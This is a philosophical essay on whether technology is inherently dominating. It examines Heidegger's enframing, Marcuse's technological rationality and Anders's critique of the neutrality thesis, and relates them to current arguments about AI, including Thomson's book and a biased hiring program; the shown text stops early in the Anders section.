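# Is technology inherently dominating? Marcuse, Anders and the debate over advanced AI

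## The question and Heidegger's answer to it

Philosophers of technology ask what technology is and how it shapes people's lives. One of their longest disputes is about where its dangers come from. The ordinary answer is that they come from the user. On this view, whether nuclear fission heats a city or destroys one depends on who controls the material and what they want. Philosophers call this the instrumental view, or the neutrality thesis. It holds that technology is a neutral means and that only its use can be good or bad.

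Three German philosophers of the twentieth century held versions of the essence claim, which is that modern technology is dangerous because of what it is, and would remain dangerous even if every user meant well. They were Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) and, after him, Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) and Günther Anders (1902–1992). The claim implies that better governments and better engineers would not remove the danger. Someone who thinks technology is dangerous only because governments constantly misuse it, or because engineers keep making terrible mistakes, therefore does not hold the essence claim.

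The dispute matters again because, in several current arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), the danger also comes from something other than bad intentions. Judging whether those arguments repeat the older claim requires knowing what that claim was. Heidegger's version comes first here because Marcuse and Anders both studied with him and argued against him.

### Two senses of domination

To be dominated is to be subject to a power one cannot check or contest. That power may belong to somebody or to nobody in particular, and the distinction matters throughout this report.

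Domination by somebody is the sense familiar from political philosophy, especially the work of Philip Pettit, who published *Republicanism* in 1997. McBride's *Freedom as non-domination* describes a revival of republican theory that has gathered pace since then. Republicans of this kind understand political liberty as independence from arbitrary power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism. Their standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The master never beats him and rarely gives an order, but he could do either tomorrow, and the slave could not stop him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of domination generally agree that such power is in some sense unconstrained and that it comes in degrees, so a person can be dominated by someone whose power over them is far from total.

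The kindly master is a problem for the instrumental view because the slave has a complaint even though the master has done nothing bad with his power. By the same reasoning, a technology could create domination without being misused, simply by putting one group at another's mercy. This falls short of the essence claim, because the complaint is about who holds the technology and on what terms. It would no longer apply if the holders had to answer to the people under them.

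Domination can also be impersonal. Suppose a factory owner lengthens the working day because her competitors have lengthened theirs. She has power over her workers, but she is also under pressure that no one in particular exerts, and her competitors face the same pressure, partly from her. Marx described the capitalist market in roughly this way, as an order that rules employers as well as workers. Pettit reserves the word "domination" for power that agents hold, so the wider usage is contested. But the essence claim would be hard to make without it, because a danger that would remain even if every user meant well cannot consist only in what some users are able to do to others.

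### From the tool to a way of revealing

Heidegger gave the lecture "The Question Concerning Technology" in 1953 and published it in 1954. He had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, lost the right to teach after the war, and resumed teaching only in 1951. The lecture is notoriously hard to read, partly because he turns ordinary German words into technical terms, but it contains an orderly argument.

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He calls this the instrumental and anthropological definition, and he finds it correct even for jet aircraft and radar stations. But he denies that a correct statement about a thing must tell us what the thing is. For example, "four grams of gold" can correctly describe a wedding ring without telling us what a wedding ring is. He also thinks the definition has practical consequences.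 People who see technology as a means will see the problem of technology as one of getting the means under control, and they will want control more urgently the more it seems to slip from them. If technology is something other than a means, this effort may be misdirected. He therefore considers the belief that technology is neutral worse than either enthusiasm or hostility, because it leaves people blind to what has hold of them.

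A means brings about an effect, so it is a kind of cause, and Heidegger goes back to Aristotle's doctrine of the four causes to ask what causing is. His example is a silver chalice. The silver is responsible for it as matter, and the look of a chalice, as opposed to that of a brooch or a ring, is responsible for it as form. The sacrificial rite is responsible too, because it settles in advance what sort of thing the vessel will be. The fourth cause is the silversmith, who, on Heidegger's reading of the Greeks, carefully considers the other three and gathers them together so that the chalice can come into view as a chalice. A modern reader instead takes the silversmith for the real cause and the other three for background.

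From this he concludes that making is a way of revealing, because it lets something that was not there for anyone appear as the thing it is. The Greeks called this bringing-forth *poiesis*, a word they used for a blossom opening as well as for craft and poetry. *Techne*, the root of our word "technology", named a kind of knowing, the competence of someone who can see a ship or house before it exists. If Heidegger is right, a technology always brings with it a way in which things appear to people, and this way of appearing is not one of the purposes people use it for.

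Heidegger considers the objection that this account may fit silversmiths but not turbines, since modern technology rests on exact physics and seems to be a different kind of thing. He replies that modern technology is also a revealing, but of a different character. Where craft brings things forth, modern technology challenges nature to supply energy that people can extract and store. A windmill turns only when the wind blows, and it stores nothing. Coal, by contrast, is mined and stockpiled so that it is ready whenever someone needs to burn it for heat, which makes steam, which drives a factory. Farming has changed in a similar way. A peasant once sowed seed and left it to the forces of growth, but agriculture is now a "mechanized food industry". Each stage of these processes exists for the sake of the next, and the aim throughout is the largest yield for the least expense.

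### The bridge and the power plant

The best-known passage of the lecture compares a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine with an old wooden bridge that joined the river's banks for hundreds of years.

The builders of the bridge had to learn the river's width, the strength of its current and where the banks would bear a load, and they fitted the bridge to what they found. The finished bridge let people walk across the Rhine and left it the river it had been. The engineers of the power plant also surveyed the river, but they needed pressure from it. The dam supplies pressure to the turbines, the turbines drive the generators, and the generators feed a network of cables that carries electricity to wherever customers want it. The river is a part of that chain, much as the turbine is. Heidegger describes this as a reversal. The bridge was built into the river, but the river "is dammed up into the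 power plant", and it is now a supplier of water power because of what the plant is.

Heidegger considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. Perhaps it is, he answers, but only as a sight on call for tour groups that the vacation industry has ordered there. The scenic river is no exception to his argument, because it too is stock for an industry.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains the contrast in terms of value: at the plant, the water counts only as energy, while the bridge invites people to contemplate other things in it, such as its beauty. This is a helpful introduction, but Heidegger's point in the lecture is narrower and concerns whether the river has to fit the structure or the structure has to fit the river. That point is also easier to defend. The old bridge must have carried troops and freight and brought in tolls,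 so the difference cannot be that only the plant serves human purposes. Even so, the distinction between older and modern technology is less clear than Heidegger wants. A medieval millpond holds back a stream overnight so that the miller can release it onto his wheel in the morning. Heidegger's test for the windmill is whether it stores energy, and by that test the millpond would count as modern technology.

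Heidegger calls things that appear in this way standing-reserve (*Bestand*). They, and in the end people too, are seen only as stock kept ready for use. His example is an airliner on the runway. As standing-reserve, the airliner is there, down to its last component, to be ready for take-off, and it has no standing apart from that readiness. One can also look at it as an object, a large metal machine.

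Heidegger extends this account to people, noting that his contemporaries had begun to talk about "human resources" and a clinic's supply of patients. He describes a forester who walks the same woodland paths as his grandfather and appears to do the same work, but works to the lumber industry's orders, whether he knows it or not. The industry supplies cellulose to meet the demand for paper, the paper goes to newspapers and magazines, and these in turn produce a public opinion that is itself available on demand. But Heidegger holds that people are never merely standing-reserve, because they take part in the ordering, which the river does not.

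Heidegger says that it is "obviously, man" who does the ordering, but he then qualifies this answer until little of it remains. People design and build the plant, but they did not choose to live in a world in which a river shows up as a source of power, any more than Plato chose that reality should show itself to him in the light of Ideas. Human beings respond to a way of revealing that already has a claim on them. Heidegger calls this claim enframing (*Gestell*, in everyday German a frame or rack), the way of revealing in which everything shows up as something to be ordered and used. Enframing is the essence of modern technology, but it is itself "nothing technological". No machine is an instance of it, and it is not a property that all machines share in the way that all oaks and birches share in being trees.

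Mathematical physics is almost two centuries older than power machinery, so it is unclear how enframing could have produced modern science. Heidegger accepts the dates but replies that enframing was already at work in early modern physics. Physicists required nature to show itself as a set of forces that can be calculated in advance, and only nature of that kind can be held ready for use. This is an interesting claim about early modern science, and it may well be true. But if the essence of technology can be at work long before any of the technology exists, it is hard to see what historical finding could count against the theory.

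### Danger, saving power and releasement

In the lecture, Heidegger locates the danger in enframing itself. "What is dangerous is not technology," he writes, and he adds that lethal machines are not the primary threat. He describes two dangers. First, people approach the point where they too must count as standing-reserve, and at that very moment they believe they are lords of the earth who meet only their own constructions wherever they look. Second, enframing drives out other ways of revealing, above all the bringing-forth of the craftsman and the poet, and it hides the fact that it is one way of revealing among several. A person who saw everything through enframing would think of the Rhine as a power source and would not notice that the river had been reduced to one.

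This loss involves no oppressor and need not hurt. It would be just as complete in a prosperous democracy with clean energy and excellent safety rules. Heidegger's position is a nearly pure form of the essence claim, because good intentions do not reduce the danger.

Heidegger does not conclude that people should smash the machines, which he thinks would be another way of staying chained to them. He calls enframing a "destining", meaning that it sends people onto one path of revealing, but he insists that it is never a fate that compels them. He takes from the poet Hölderlin the thought that where the danger is, the saving power also grows. His reasoning is roughly that someone who recognizes enframing as a way of revealing also sees that things can show up in other ways, and that no way of revealing happens without human beings taking part. People can see this only by looking hard at the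 danger. Heidegger holds that human action can never directly counter the danger, but that reflection can prepare for a change. He looks for that change in art, which the Greeks also called *techne*, though he says "no one can tell" whether art can do what he hopes.

In the 1953 lecture, Heidegger speaks of preparing a "free relationship" to technology. He gave this attitude its better-known name, releasement (*Gelassenheit*), in a 1955 address that he published in 1959. The German word suggests both composure and letting something be. A person who has this attitude uses technical devices where they are needed and can put them down again, because the devices do not determine what matters to that person. An individual might reach this stance even if all the dams on the Rhine remained in place.

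### Thomson on AI

The fullest recent attempt to apply this account to AI is *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, by the American philosopher Iain Thomson (2025). Thomson finds two meanings in the phrase "age of artificial intelligence". The first is the familiar promise that AI will transform the world. In the second, "artificial" means fake, and the age is one in which people mistake calculation for thought and treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could simply have more of. Thomson reads Heidegger as saying that the essence of technology was in place long before computers and helped prepare the way for them, so AI is a visible part of this second condition rather than its source.

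On this view, many of the usual responses to AI repeat the attitude they are meant to correct. Thomson's first example is the open letter of March 2023, in which nearly 35,000 people called for a pause in AI development. He thinks the pressure to act at once, and to count only immediate control as a real response, is itself a symptom of enframing. He makes a similar complaint about *The Age of AI* by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, which urges readers to shape the future with their values. For Thomson, the idea that people can impose values on the future at will is a large part of the trouble. But he accepts that symptoms also need treatment, since in medicine they may kill the patient while the doctors are still looking for the cause, and he admits that Heidegger tends to neglect this need.

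Thomson gives modest examples of what a free relation to AI would be. People already use technology against enframing when they look through a microscope and notice something they would otherwise have missed, or when they compose a new kind of music on a synthesizer. They can also use ChatGPT this way, to explore and criticise our technological ambitions. Whether a use is free depends on whether the user is trying to bring out something that is really there or only to get the most for the least. On his analysis, students who let a chatbot write their essays are behaving rationally if education is a way of obtaining the best-paid job with the least work. He would change their understanding of education before tightening the rules.

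Thomson worries most that people will settle for work that falls short of the best humans can do. He takes from his teacher Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, the idea that computers becoming like us is less of a risk than our becoming like them. If a system can write a story on demand, in a reader's favourite style and with the reader as its hero, many readers may decide that the story is good enough even if it is only 70 percent as good as the best human work. Thomson extends the point to films and to self-driving cars, which he expects to remain far worse than the best human drivers.

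The figure is his own illustration, and he based his low opinion of machine writing largely on ChatGPT-4, which was an old model by late 2026. His confidence that AI will stay well below the best human work is therefore the weakest part of the book. But he also objects that a reader who orders stories to taste never meets anything outside that taste. This objection would hold even if the stories were superb, and a Heideggerian has more reason to press it than the one about quality.

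### Where domination drops out

Heidegger's account covers surprisingly little of the two senses of domination. He says almost nothing about rule by some people over others. He comes closest with the forester, whom the lumber industry commands for the sake of profit, but he moves on to cellulose without asking who takes the profit or what the forester could do about it. The lumber baron and the forester both stand within enframing, and it makes no difference to the analysis that one gives the orders and the other carries them out.

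Enframing looks more like impersonal domination, since it constrains everyone and nobody is in charge of it. But the fit is still poor, because enframing deprives people of other ways in which the world might appear. A market that forces a factory owner to lengthen the working day takes away something more ordinary. She could at least campaign for a law against it, whereas no law could change a way of revealing.

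Heidegger left politics out deliberately. In a passage Thomson quotes from the lectures *What Is Called Thinking?*, Heidegger grants that social, economic, political and moral questions about technology are important but says that none of them reaches "the core of the matter". Thomson largely follows him, and describes the capitalist economy as an expression of the technological understanding of being. Treating politics as secondary can seriously weaken the theory. In an earlier version of the technology lecture, from 1949, Heidegger declared that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in the gas chambers. A theory that classes the two together without addressing who did what to whom omits something that an account of danger needs.

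A smaller case from Thomson's footnotes shows the same gap in AI. A company screened job applications with a program that had learned from the company's past data, and as a result the program added points for applicants who mentioned baseball and deducted points for those who mentioned softball. Enframing can explain why a firm would want to rank human beings as stock, but explaining why women ended up at the bottom of the ranking requires asking about power among people. Thomson agrees that harms of this kind are the true and immediate threat from AI, but the theory of enframing did not lead him to them.

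Marcuse and Anders both tried to supply what Heidegger's account lacked without returning to the instrumental view. Marcuse worked under Heidegger at Freiburg from 1928 to 1932 and later argued that the domination of people by people is built into technical reason itself. Anders, then called Günther Stern, attended Heidegger's courses in the 1920s and later criticized his philosophy for neglecting hunger, the economy and actual machines.

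## Marcuse: domination built into technical reason

Heidegger's main work, *Being and Time*, drew Marcuse to him. Marcuse read it when it came out in 1927, as he recalled in *Heidegger's Politics* (1977), an interview with the philosopher Frederick Olafson. After leaving Freiburg, he joined the Institute for Social Research, the home of the Marxist thinkers known as the Frankfurt School, and followed it into exile in New York.

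Technology had played no part in Marcuse's attraction to Heidegger. Abromeit (2010) points out in *Left Heideggerianism or Phenomenological Marxism* that Marcuse began to write about it only around 1941, when he was trying to understand Nazi Germany and the rise of the giant corporation. So he started from the way some people use machines and bureaucracy to rule others, which Heidegger had left out.

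### The motorist of 1941

In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) distinguished technics from technology. Technics is the apparatus of industry, transport and communication. Technology is the whole social process in which people organise their work and relations around that apparatus, and it includes the people themselves. His position on technics was close to the instrumental view. "Technics by itself can promote authoritarianism as well as liberty," he wrote, and scarcity as well as abundance. His example of the bad outcome was Nazi Germany, whose rulers ran a highly mechanised economy with great efficiency for the sake of oppression.

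Marcuse worried about a change in what people count as reasonable. The philosophers of early modern individualism had thought a person rational if he used his own judgement to criticise the standards around him. Marcuse believed that this ideal depended on an economy of independent competitors, in which a man's achievements were largely his own work. Mechanisation favoured the firms with the most equipment, which took control of weaker ones. Most people then spent their days on tasks that someone else had defined. Marcuse called the form of reason that suits this life "technological rationality". Its standard is efficiency within the existing apparatus, so a rational person is free to choose the best means to a goal he did not set.

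Marcuse gives the example of a man driving to a distant place. The man picks his route from a highway map, on which towns, lakes and mountains appear as obstacles to get around. Signs tell him what to do and point out the beauties of nature. Someone has already built a parking space where the view is widest, and a giant advertisement tells him when to stop for a soft drink. Marcuse grants that these arrangements serve the driver's safety and comfort, that other people have done his thinking for him "and perhaps for the better", and that he would be a crank to insist on his freedom of action.

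The example is a good one because nobody coerces or deceives the driver, yet on Marcuse's account he may lose the ability to imagine that people could have arranged things differently. But it is also a mild case, since following the road signs is only a slight burden and he can still vote against the next highway.

Marcuse has a stronger example in scientific management, the system of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Taylor proposed to replace the foreman's whims with exact knowledge of how long each job should take, which would bind employers and workers equally, like a law of nature. A worker who complained about the pace would then be disputing a measurement rather than arguing with his boss. But Taylor also wrote that management would handle every protest, and management wanted the higher output. The efficient arrangement here hides a conflict of interest, which it did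 not obviously do in the highway example.

The essay is nevertheless hopeful. It argues that standardised work makes jobs easier to learn, so the gap between those who command and those who obey depends increasingly on power and less on ability. Marcuse thought that a public bureaucracy under democratic control could protect people from private interests, and that machines might one day free them from most necessary labour. He rejected calls to abandon industry because he thought they taught people to distrust the instruments that could liberate them. The editors who later reprinted the essay call its belief in neutral technics and democratic reform "anomalous" compared with the position he became known for.

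### What had changed by 1964

After the Nazi state fell, Marcuse found technological rationality in other societies too. He saw it in the Soviet Union in *Soviet Marxism* (1958), where he wrote, in a line that Abromeit quotes, that dissent was also "a technical stupidity, sabotage, mistreatment of the machine". In *One-Dimensional Man* he described it in the prosperous West, where the groups that Marxists had expected to overthrow capitalism now shared in its benefits.

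Marcuse (1964) notes at the start of chapter 6 of *One-Dimensional Man* that great entrepreneurs had come to accept government regulation, while socialist countries were building socialism through domination. If such different systems produce similar results, the fault may lie in something they share, so Marcuse had a reason to look beyond who owns the machines.

Marcuse describes domination as both personal and impersonal. In his account, slaves once depended on masters and serfs on lords, whereas people in industrial society depend on an "objective order of things", which includes economic laws and the market. But he insists that this order is itself a result of domination and still benefits those he calls "the masters of the apparatus". He also thinks that the administration of society absorbs its own administrators. The factory owner under pressure from her competitors would fit this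 description well, since she is both a ruler and one of the ruled.

Marcuse then asks whether one can blame all this on the way society has applied science. In 1941 he would more or less have said yes. Now he replies that the general direction of the applications "was inherent in pure science", even where scientists had no practical purpose. This is a much stronger claim, and he spends most of chapter 6 trying to support it.

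### The argument of chapter 6

The chapter takes long detours through the philosophy of physics, but the argument underneath has five steps.

1. Modern science describes nature in mathematical terms and no longer asks what anything is for. Lotz, in *The origin of one-dimensionality* (2026), gives the example of a tree. A medieval philosopher asked what a tree is, and the answer included its place in the cosmos, whereas a modern scientist asks how it works. Since purposes and values are no longer part of objective reality, people come to treat them as matters of preference. Peace and justice keep their dignity, but they "count less in the real business of life".

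2. If nature has no purposes of its own, nothing limits what people may do with it except the physical resistance of matter. It appears to them as stuff that they can organise and control. Marcuse calls this prior projection of nature the technological a priori, because it comes before any particular machine. Here he quotes Heidegger, for whom the use of machinery is "not technics itself" but only a means of realising the essence of technics. Marcuse is not accusing physicists of designing their concepts as tools. A physicist may care about nothing except the truth, but the nature she studies is already the kind of thing that people can calculate and handle.

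3. A science that prescribes no ends can serve practically any end. Marcuse thinks that this neutrality has consequences of its own. A means without an end must get one from somewhere, and it gets one from the society that builds it. Where some people rule others, a neutral method will develop in the direction that their rule requires. Neutrality therefore has a political content.

4. Society treats people in the way that science treats matter. Capitalism freed men from personal dependence on a lord and then related them to one another as units of labour power, which employers measure in units of time. Science removed all qualities from matter except the quantifiable ones, and the labour market did much the same to workers. In this way, Marcuse argues, the method that made the domination of nature effective also supplied the concepts and instruments for dominating people.

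5. The apparatus makes life more comfortable and work more productive, so obedience to it looks like good sense. The lack of freedom "appears neither as irrational nor as political". Marcuse concludes that domination now extends itself "not only through technology but as technology". The technical requirement does the work that a ruler's command used to do, and people find it much harder to refuse a requirement than a command.

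### Where the steps are weak

Purposes can be real even though physics does not describe them. A doctor cannot learn from chemistry why her patients ought to recover, but she does not conclude that recovery is a matter of taste. Marcuse would probably answer that he is describing how people in a scientific culture behave, whether or not their behaviour is logical. He offers little evidence for this empirical claim. The civil rights movement, which was near its height when the book came out, seems to count against the idea that justice had become a mere ideal that could disturb nobody.

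The claim about neutrality is the most interesting of the five, and Marcuse appears to concede a great deal to its critics. He writes that one may insist that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, and that a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) can be as useful to a war party as to a peace party. If so, the machine seems to be neutral, and only the administration using it matters.

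But Marcuse concedes less than he seems to, because both of his examples for the computer are administrations, and he has already said that the socialist countries of his time proceed by domination. A machine that suits two kinds of central administration may not suit people who want to manage their own affairs without one. He also says that technics "circumscribes an entire culture" once it becomes the universal form of production, so doing all of a society's work by computer changes that society, even though a single computer might not. The concession is therefore compatible with his argument, though it does not help prove it.

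The comparison between physics and the labour market needs more support. Marcuse asks whether the connection might be "simply the work of sociological hindsight". He replies that science was instrumental from the start, but says he is not concerned with the historical relation between science and society at the beginning of the modern period. It is odd to set this history aside, because if merchants and employers had been measuring goods and hours for their own reasons long before Galileo, the resemblance might have nothing to do with physics.

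Lotz tries to use Marx to supply the missing connection. In a market, a quantity of linen can be worth a quantity of iron only if people treat both as amounts of the same thing, value. Lotz argues that capitalism projects this sameness onto everything in advance, much as physics projects a mathematical order onto nature. On this account, the market could explain why employers treat workers as quantities without any appeal to Galileo. Lotz thinks Marcuse missed the connection because he held to an older reading of Marx. If Lotz is right, the domination comes from capitalism, which weakens the claim that it was inherent in pure science.

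### Husserl against Piaget

Marcuse acknowledges a gap in his argument. Even if scientific concepts are entirely instrumental, he says, this would not yet show that science is linked to a particular form of society, because its instrumental character might have some other source.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that mathematical ideas come from very general features of human action, such as putting things together, ordering them and moving them about, rather than from objects. These actions depend on coordinations inherited as reflexes and instincts. If Piaget is right, science would be practical at its root, as Marcuse says, but that root would be biological. Every human society, free or unfree, would then have reason to develop the same mathematics.

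Marcuse objects that Piaget's account puts the foundation of science outside history. He also suspects that the argument is circular. Piaget says that the coordination of particular actions is logical and mathematical by its very nature, but Marcuse does not see why it should be, unless those actions are already the operations of modern physics. This worry is reasonable for physics but seems weaker against Piaget's account of arithmetic, since people in very different societies sort and count things.

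To replace Piaget, Marcuse turns to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology and Heidegger's teacher. In *The Crisis of European Sciences*, Husserl argued that Galileo inherited geometry without asking where it had come from. Geometry began in land surveying. Surveyors reused certain basic shapes to measure fields, and geometers then made the shapes perfect. The science still depended on the practical world in which people measure land, which Husserl called the life-world, but the later success of mathematics hid this dependence. People came to believe that the formulas described an independent and absolute truth, when in fact they were a method for dealing with the life-world. Above all, the method gave people foresight, since anyone who has the formula knows what to expect.

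Marcuse adds a political argument to Husserl's account of Galilean science. He argues that this science treats the world in advance as calculable relations among exactly identifiable units. Unmeasurable qualities get in the way of organising "men and things" to extract power from them. He concludes that the scientific project belongs to a particular society, and that science extends that society's way of seeing without changing it, despite its revolutions in theory. He admits that he may be overinterpreting Husserl here.

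Marcuse probably reads more into Husserl than is there. Husserl shows how a science could keep the marks of the practice it grew from, which gives Marcuse a historical alternative to Piaget. But surveying is a poor example of domination, because a village needs to measure fields to divide the land equally, just as a landlord needs to measure them to collect rent. As Lotz notes, Husserl did not consider politics, law or social institutions when he wrote about the practical basis of science. Marcuse himself adds the claim that this practice was one of ruling people, and Husserl gives him no argument for it. Husserl's account therefore only partly connects the instrumental character of science to the domination of people.

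If science took its form from a particular society, as Marcuse argues by appeal to Husserl, another society might give it a different form, a possibility he welcomes. Thinkers who root technical reason in biology cannot accept this possibility, and Jürgen Habermas later objected to Marcuse on that ground.

### Rebuilding the apparatus

Marcuse describes the alternative in chapter 9, "The Catastrophe of Liberation". Liberation would be a catastrophe for the existing direction of technical progress, but people would keep the machines. He calls the technical base "the very base of all forms of human freedom", because it alone can satisfy everyone's needs and reduce toil. A free society would rebuild that base for different ends.

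The new ends would shape the design of the machinery as well as its use. Marcuse calls this the translation of values into technical tasks. For freedom from want, one can calculate the least labour that would meet the vital needs of everyone in a society. One can also calculate how much care that society could give to people who are ill or old, and so how far it could relieve them of fear. Engineers could work towards these figures as they now work towards output. He says the obstacles are political and easy to identify.

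Marcuse begins by complaining that science measured everything but left out what the measuring was for. He still recommends calculation when it serves a purpose, such as working out the minimum of labour needed to feed everyone. He does not want to return to purposes in nature, and he denies that he is proposing a "qualitative physics". He grants that science has far greater objective validity than anything before it.

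He similarly distinguishes repressive mastery of nature from liberating mastery, which reduces misery, violence and cruelty. He separates cultivating the soil from destroying it, and clearing a forest from wholesale deforestation. The wealthy countries would also have to give up part of what he calls their overdevelopment. He did not want them to return to honest poverty, since ending waste and permanent preparation for war would leave more wealth to distribute.

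Technical progress cannot bring any of this about by itself. That would take what Marcuse calls a "political reversal", and he warns against a fetishism of technology that he found mainly among his fellow Marxists. Putting the apparatus under a new state and a central plan would not be enough, because technology would still depend on ends that come from outside it, and free individuals would have to set those ends for themselves.

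It is hard to see where such individuals would come from, because by Marcuse's own account the apparatus has shaped people to want more of what it offers. He imagines all advertising and mass media suddenly stopping, an example he admits is fantastic. People would fall into a "traumatic void" in which they might begin to think for themselves, but they would find the experience unbearable. If people's present wishes are products of the system, someone has to decide which ones to discount, and Marcuse has no procedure for that. This is one instance of the "democratic deficit" that Abromeit finds in his thought.

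The proposal for a new science is also much weaker than the proposal for a new technology. In chapter 6 Marcuse predicts that scientists in a pacified world would reach "essentially different concepts of nature" and establish "essentially different facts", but he gives no example of such a fact. His actual examples, such as care for the old and a shorter working day, require different priorities in engineering and public spending, but no new physics.

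### Is the domination essential or historical?

Marcuse's texts support both answers. The strongest sentence for an essential link comes near the end of chapter 6, where he writes that reason "is necessarily mastery, domination". He thinks that anyone who brings a particular thing under a general concept gains power over it. For example, someone who knows what oaks are can recognise a particular oak, predict how it will grow and decide what to do with it.

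But this sentence describes all reasoning, Aristotle's as much as a modern engineer's, so it cannot explain what is special about modern technology. Marcuse accepts that it applies to both, since he rejects the idea that ancient thinkers merely contemplated while modern ones control. Bringing an oak under a concept is also not domination in the sense that matters here, because an oak, unlike a worker, has no standing to contest the power anyone has over it. Marcuse goes on to say that the logic of mastery develops differently in different kinds of thought, and chapter 9 depends on one of those kinds being liberating.

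In another strong sentence, which Lotz quotes from his collected papers, Marcuse writes that "technicity requires domination". Yet even in this passage, he goes on to hold a society that has lost sight of technology's ultimate purpose responsible for the misery that technology causes.

In several other statements, however, Marcuse plainly treats the fault as historical. Marcuse (1967) held that all the forces needed for a free society "are at hand" and that society is mobilised against using them. In a late text that Abromeit quotes, he asks whether it is still necessary to repeat that science and technology are great vehicles of liberation, and that "only their use and restriction in the repressive society" turns them into vehicles of domination. Taken alone, this is almost the instrumental view he had attacked in 1964.

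Marcuse's remarks about Heidegger in the Olafson interview point the same way. Volarevic and Sekulic (2022) report in *Ontological Foundations of the Consumer Society* that Marcuse found Heidegger's later writing on technology hard to understand, and thought the parts he did understand were fatalistic. He objected that Heidegger treated technology and the like as "forces in-themselves", cut off from the relations of power that give them their function. This is a fair criticism of Heidegger's lecture on technology, but it is less clear how far it can settle what Marcuse himself had meant in 1964. In his later years Marcuse also denied that Heidegger had influenced him after 1932, although he had quoted Heidegger at a central point of his best-known book. The editors who reprinted Olafson's interview call it "important, if rather one-sided".

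The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who studied with Marcuse and has his own theory of how people might redesign technology, finds two strands in Marcuse's thought. In the first, which comes from Marx, technical progress would benefit everyone once people had freed it from capitalism. In the second, which is closer to Heidegger, technical reason is inherently suited to domination and could not serve a free society unless it changed fundamentally. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg doubts that Marcuse ever reconciled the two. He says Marcuse wanted to "have his conceptual cake and eat it too" by making the most extreme criticism of technology available while refusing to join the machine-breakers.

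Feenberg also thinks that Marcuse's debt to Heidegger is older and deeper than the one quotation. In *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Philosophy of Technology* he recalls being surprised to find that the two men share an interpretation of Aristotle, which seems to go back to Heidegger's early courses. This is plausible, because Marcuse's farmer, who cultivates the soil without destroying it, has something in common with Heidegger's silversmith, who works with what the silver and the chalice require.

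Abromeit disagrees. He argues that Marcuse was a Marxist throughout, that he took more from Husserl than from Heidegger, and that he used both to deepen a theory whose framework came from Marx. Unlike Heidegger, Marcuse believed that modern industry had a liberating side and that the rationalist tradition was worth defending. All of this seems right, but one of Abromeit's main quotations is incomplete. He quotes Marcuse as saying that the mode of production, "not technics", is the basic historical factor. Marcuse was explaining the Marxist position there in order to go beyond it. He continues with "However" and claims that technics circumscribes an entire culture once it has become the universal form of production.

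Lotz takes a position between them, holding that Marcuse took the concept of technological rationality from Heidegger and turned it into a concept of social domination. He grants that in Marcuse's later philosophy the domination rests on capitalism, but adds that Marcuse "remained a technological determinist", meaning that he saw technology as driving social change. Lotz does not argue for this charge in any detail, and it fits badly with Marcuse's claim that technical progress could never liberate anyone without a political reversal.

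The historical reading is the better one, provided that it does not reduce Marcuse to the view that the machines are good and only the people who control them are bad. Even if every manager in 1964 had suddenly become well-meaning, they would still have had assembly lines designed around interchangeable workers and account books that recorded hours but not exhaustion. Marcuse's point is that this equipment would still have served the old ends. To that extent he agrees with the essence claim, since the danger does not depend on what users intend. But he also believed that a different society could build different equipment, and the essence claim rules out that remedy. At most, he held the essence claim about technology as it had developed so far.

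### The argument applied to a hiring program

Feenberg suggests that Marcuse's concepts, if developed further, might help with present disputes such as internet surveillance. Software that ranks people is another natural case. The hiring program in Thomson's footnote, a simple example of AI that marked applicants down for mentioning softball, is a useful test of these concepts.

Marcuse's account of neutrality fits this program better than enframing does. A method that learns from examples can be fitted to almost any record, and nothing in it is specific to women or softball. Because the method is neutral in this way, the company's past decisions could supply its standard without anyone intending the result. Marcuse's account of Taylor fits too, since a rejected applicant who objects to her score has to show that an apparent measurement partly repeats managers' earlier decisions.

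The ranking also has a simpler explanation, which is that an open-ended tool takes its ends from the people who build it and the records they use. This explanation does not require the claim that quantification in physics led to the domination of people. The remedies are ordinary too, since the company could train the program on other data or stop using it, and a law could require either. This favours the historical reading over the essential one, though a single program cannot show what would happen in an economy that ran on such programs throughout.

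Abromeit raises a more general doubt about whether Marcuse's theory still applies. The theory reflects the age of the assembly line, and he thinks rigid centralisation and repressive standardisation no longer define production. A program that assesses each applicant separately, or a chatbot that answers each user differently, does not look like standardisation. But Marcuse had part of an answer in 1941, when he observed that employers were already paying close attention to the "human side" of each worker, including his aptitudes and habits, to fit him more dependably to the job.

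## Anders: devices that decide for their users

Anders thought that a device changes its owner's life whatever the owner does with it. Marcuse accepted that the same computer could serve a capitalist administration as well as a socialist one, but Anders would not have accepted this even of a radio. He spent much of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (translated as both *The Obsolescence of Man* and *The Obsolescence of the Human*), trying to show how devices change their owners' lives.

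The first volume appeared in 1956 and the second in 1980. No full English translation of the first was published until Christopher John Müller's in December 2025. The book is uneven. Pollman reports in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that Anders told Marcuse in a letter that it was "cobbled together". It contains essays on shame, broadcasting, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot* and the atomic bomb, and some of the material goes back to his exile in the United States, where he lived on odd jobs. He called his method occasional philosophy because he began from particular experiences, such as work on an assembly line, and noticed only afterwards that his conclusions fitted together. Starting from assembly lines and television sets was already a departure from Heidegger, who had insisted that the essence of technology is nothing technological.

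### No means is only a means

In his essay on radio and television in *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume I*, Anders argues that some consequences of a device follow from having it at all, whether the owner's purposes are good or bad. He makes this argument under the heading "No Means Is Only a Means", in reply to the objection he expects from readers that nobody can judge these devices in general because everything depends on how people use them. He considers this instrumental view a leftover from the first industrial revolution.

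The essay opens with a fable about a king who dislikes the way his son leaves the main roads and wanders about forming his own opinions of the world. The king gives him a carriage and horses and tells him, "Now you do not need to walk." He means that the prince is no longer allowed to walk, and as a result the prince no longer can. The prince is free to use the carriage for any purpose, in the sense that he can choose his destination. But a carriage needs a road, so wherever he chooses to go, he will never again see what lies away from the roads.

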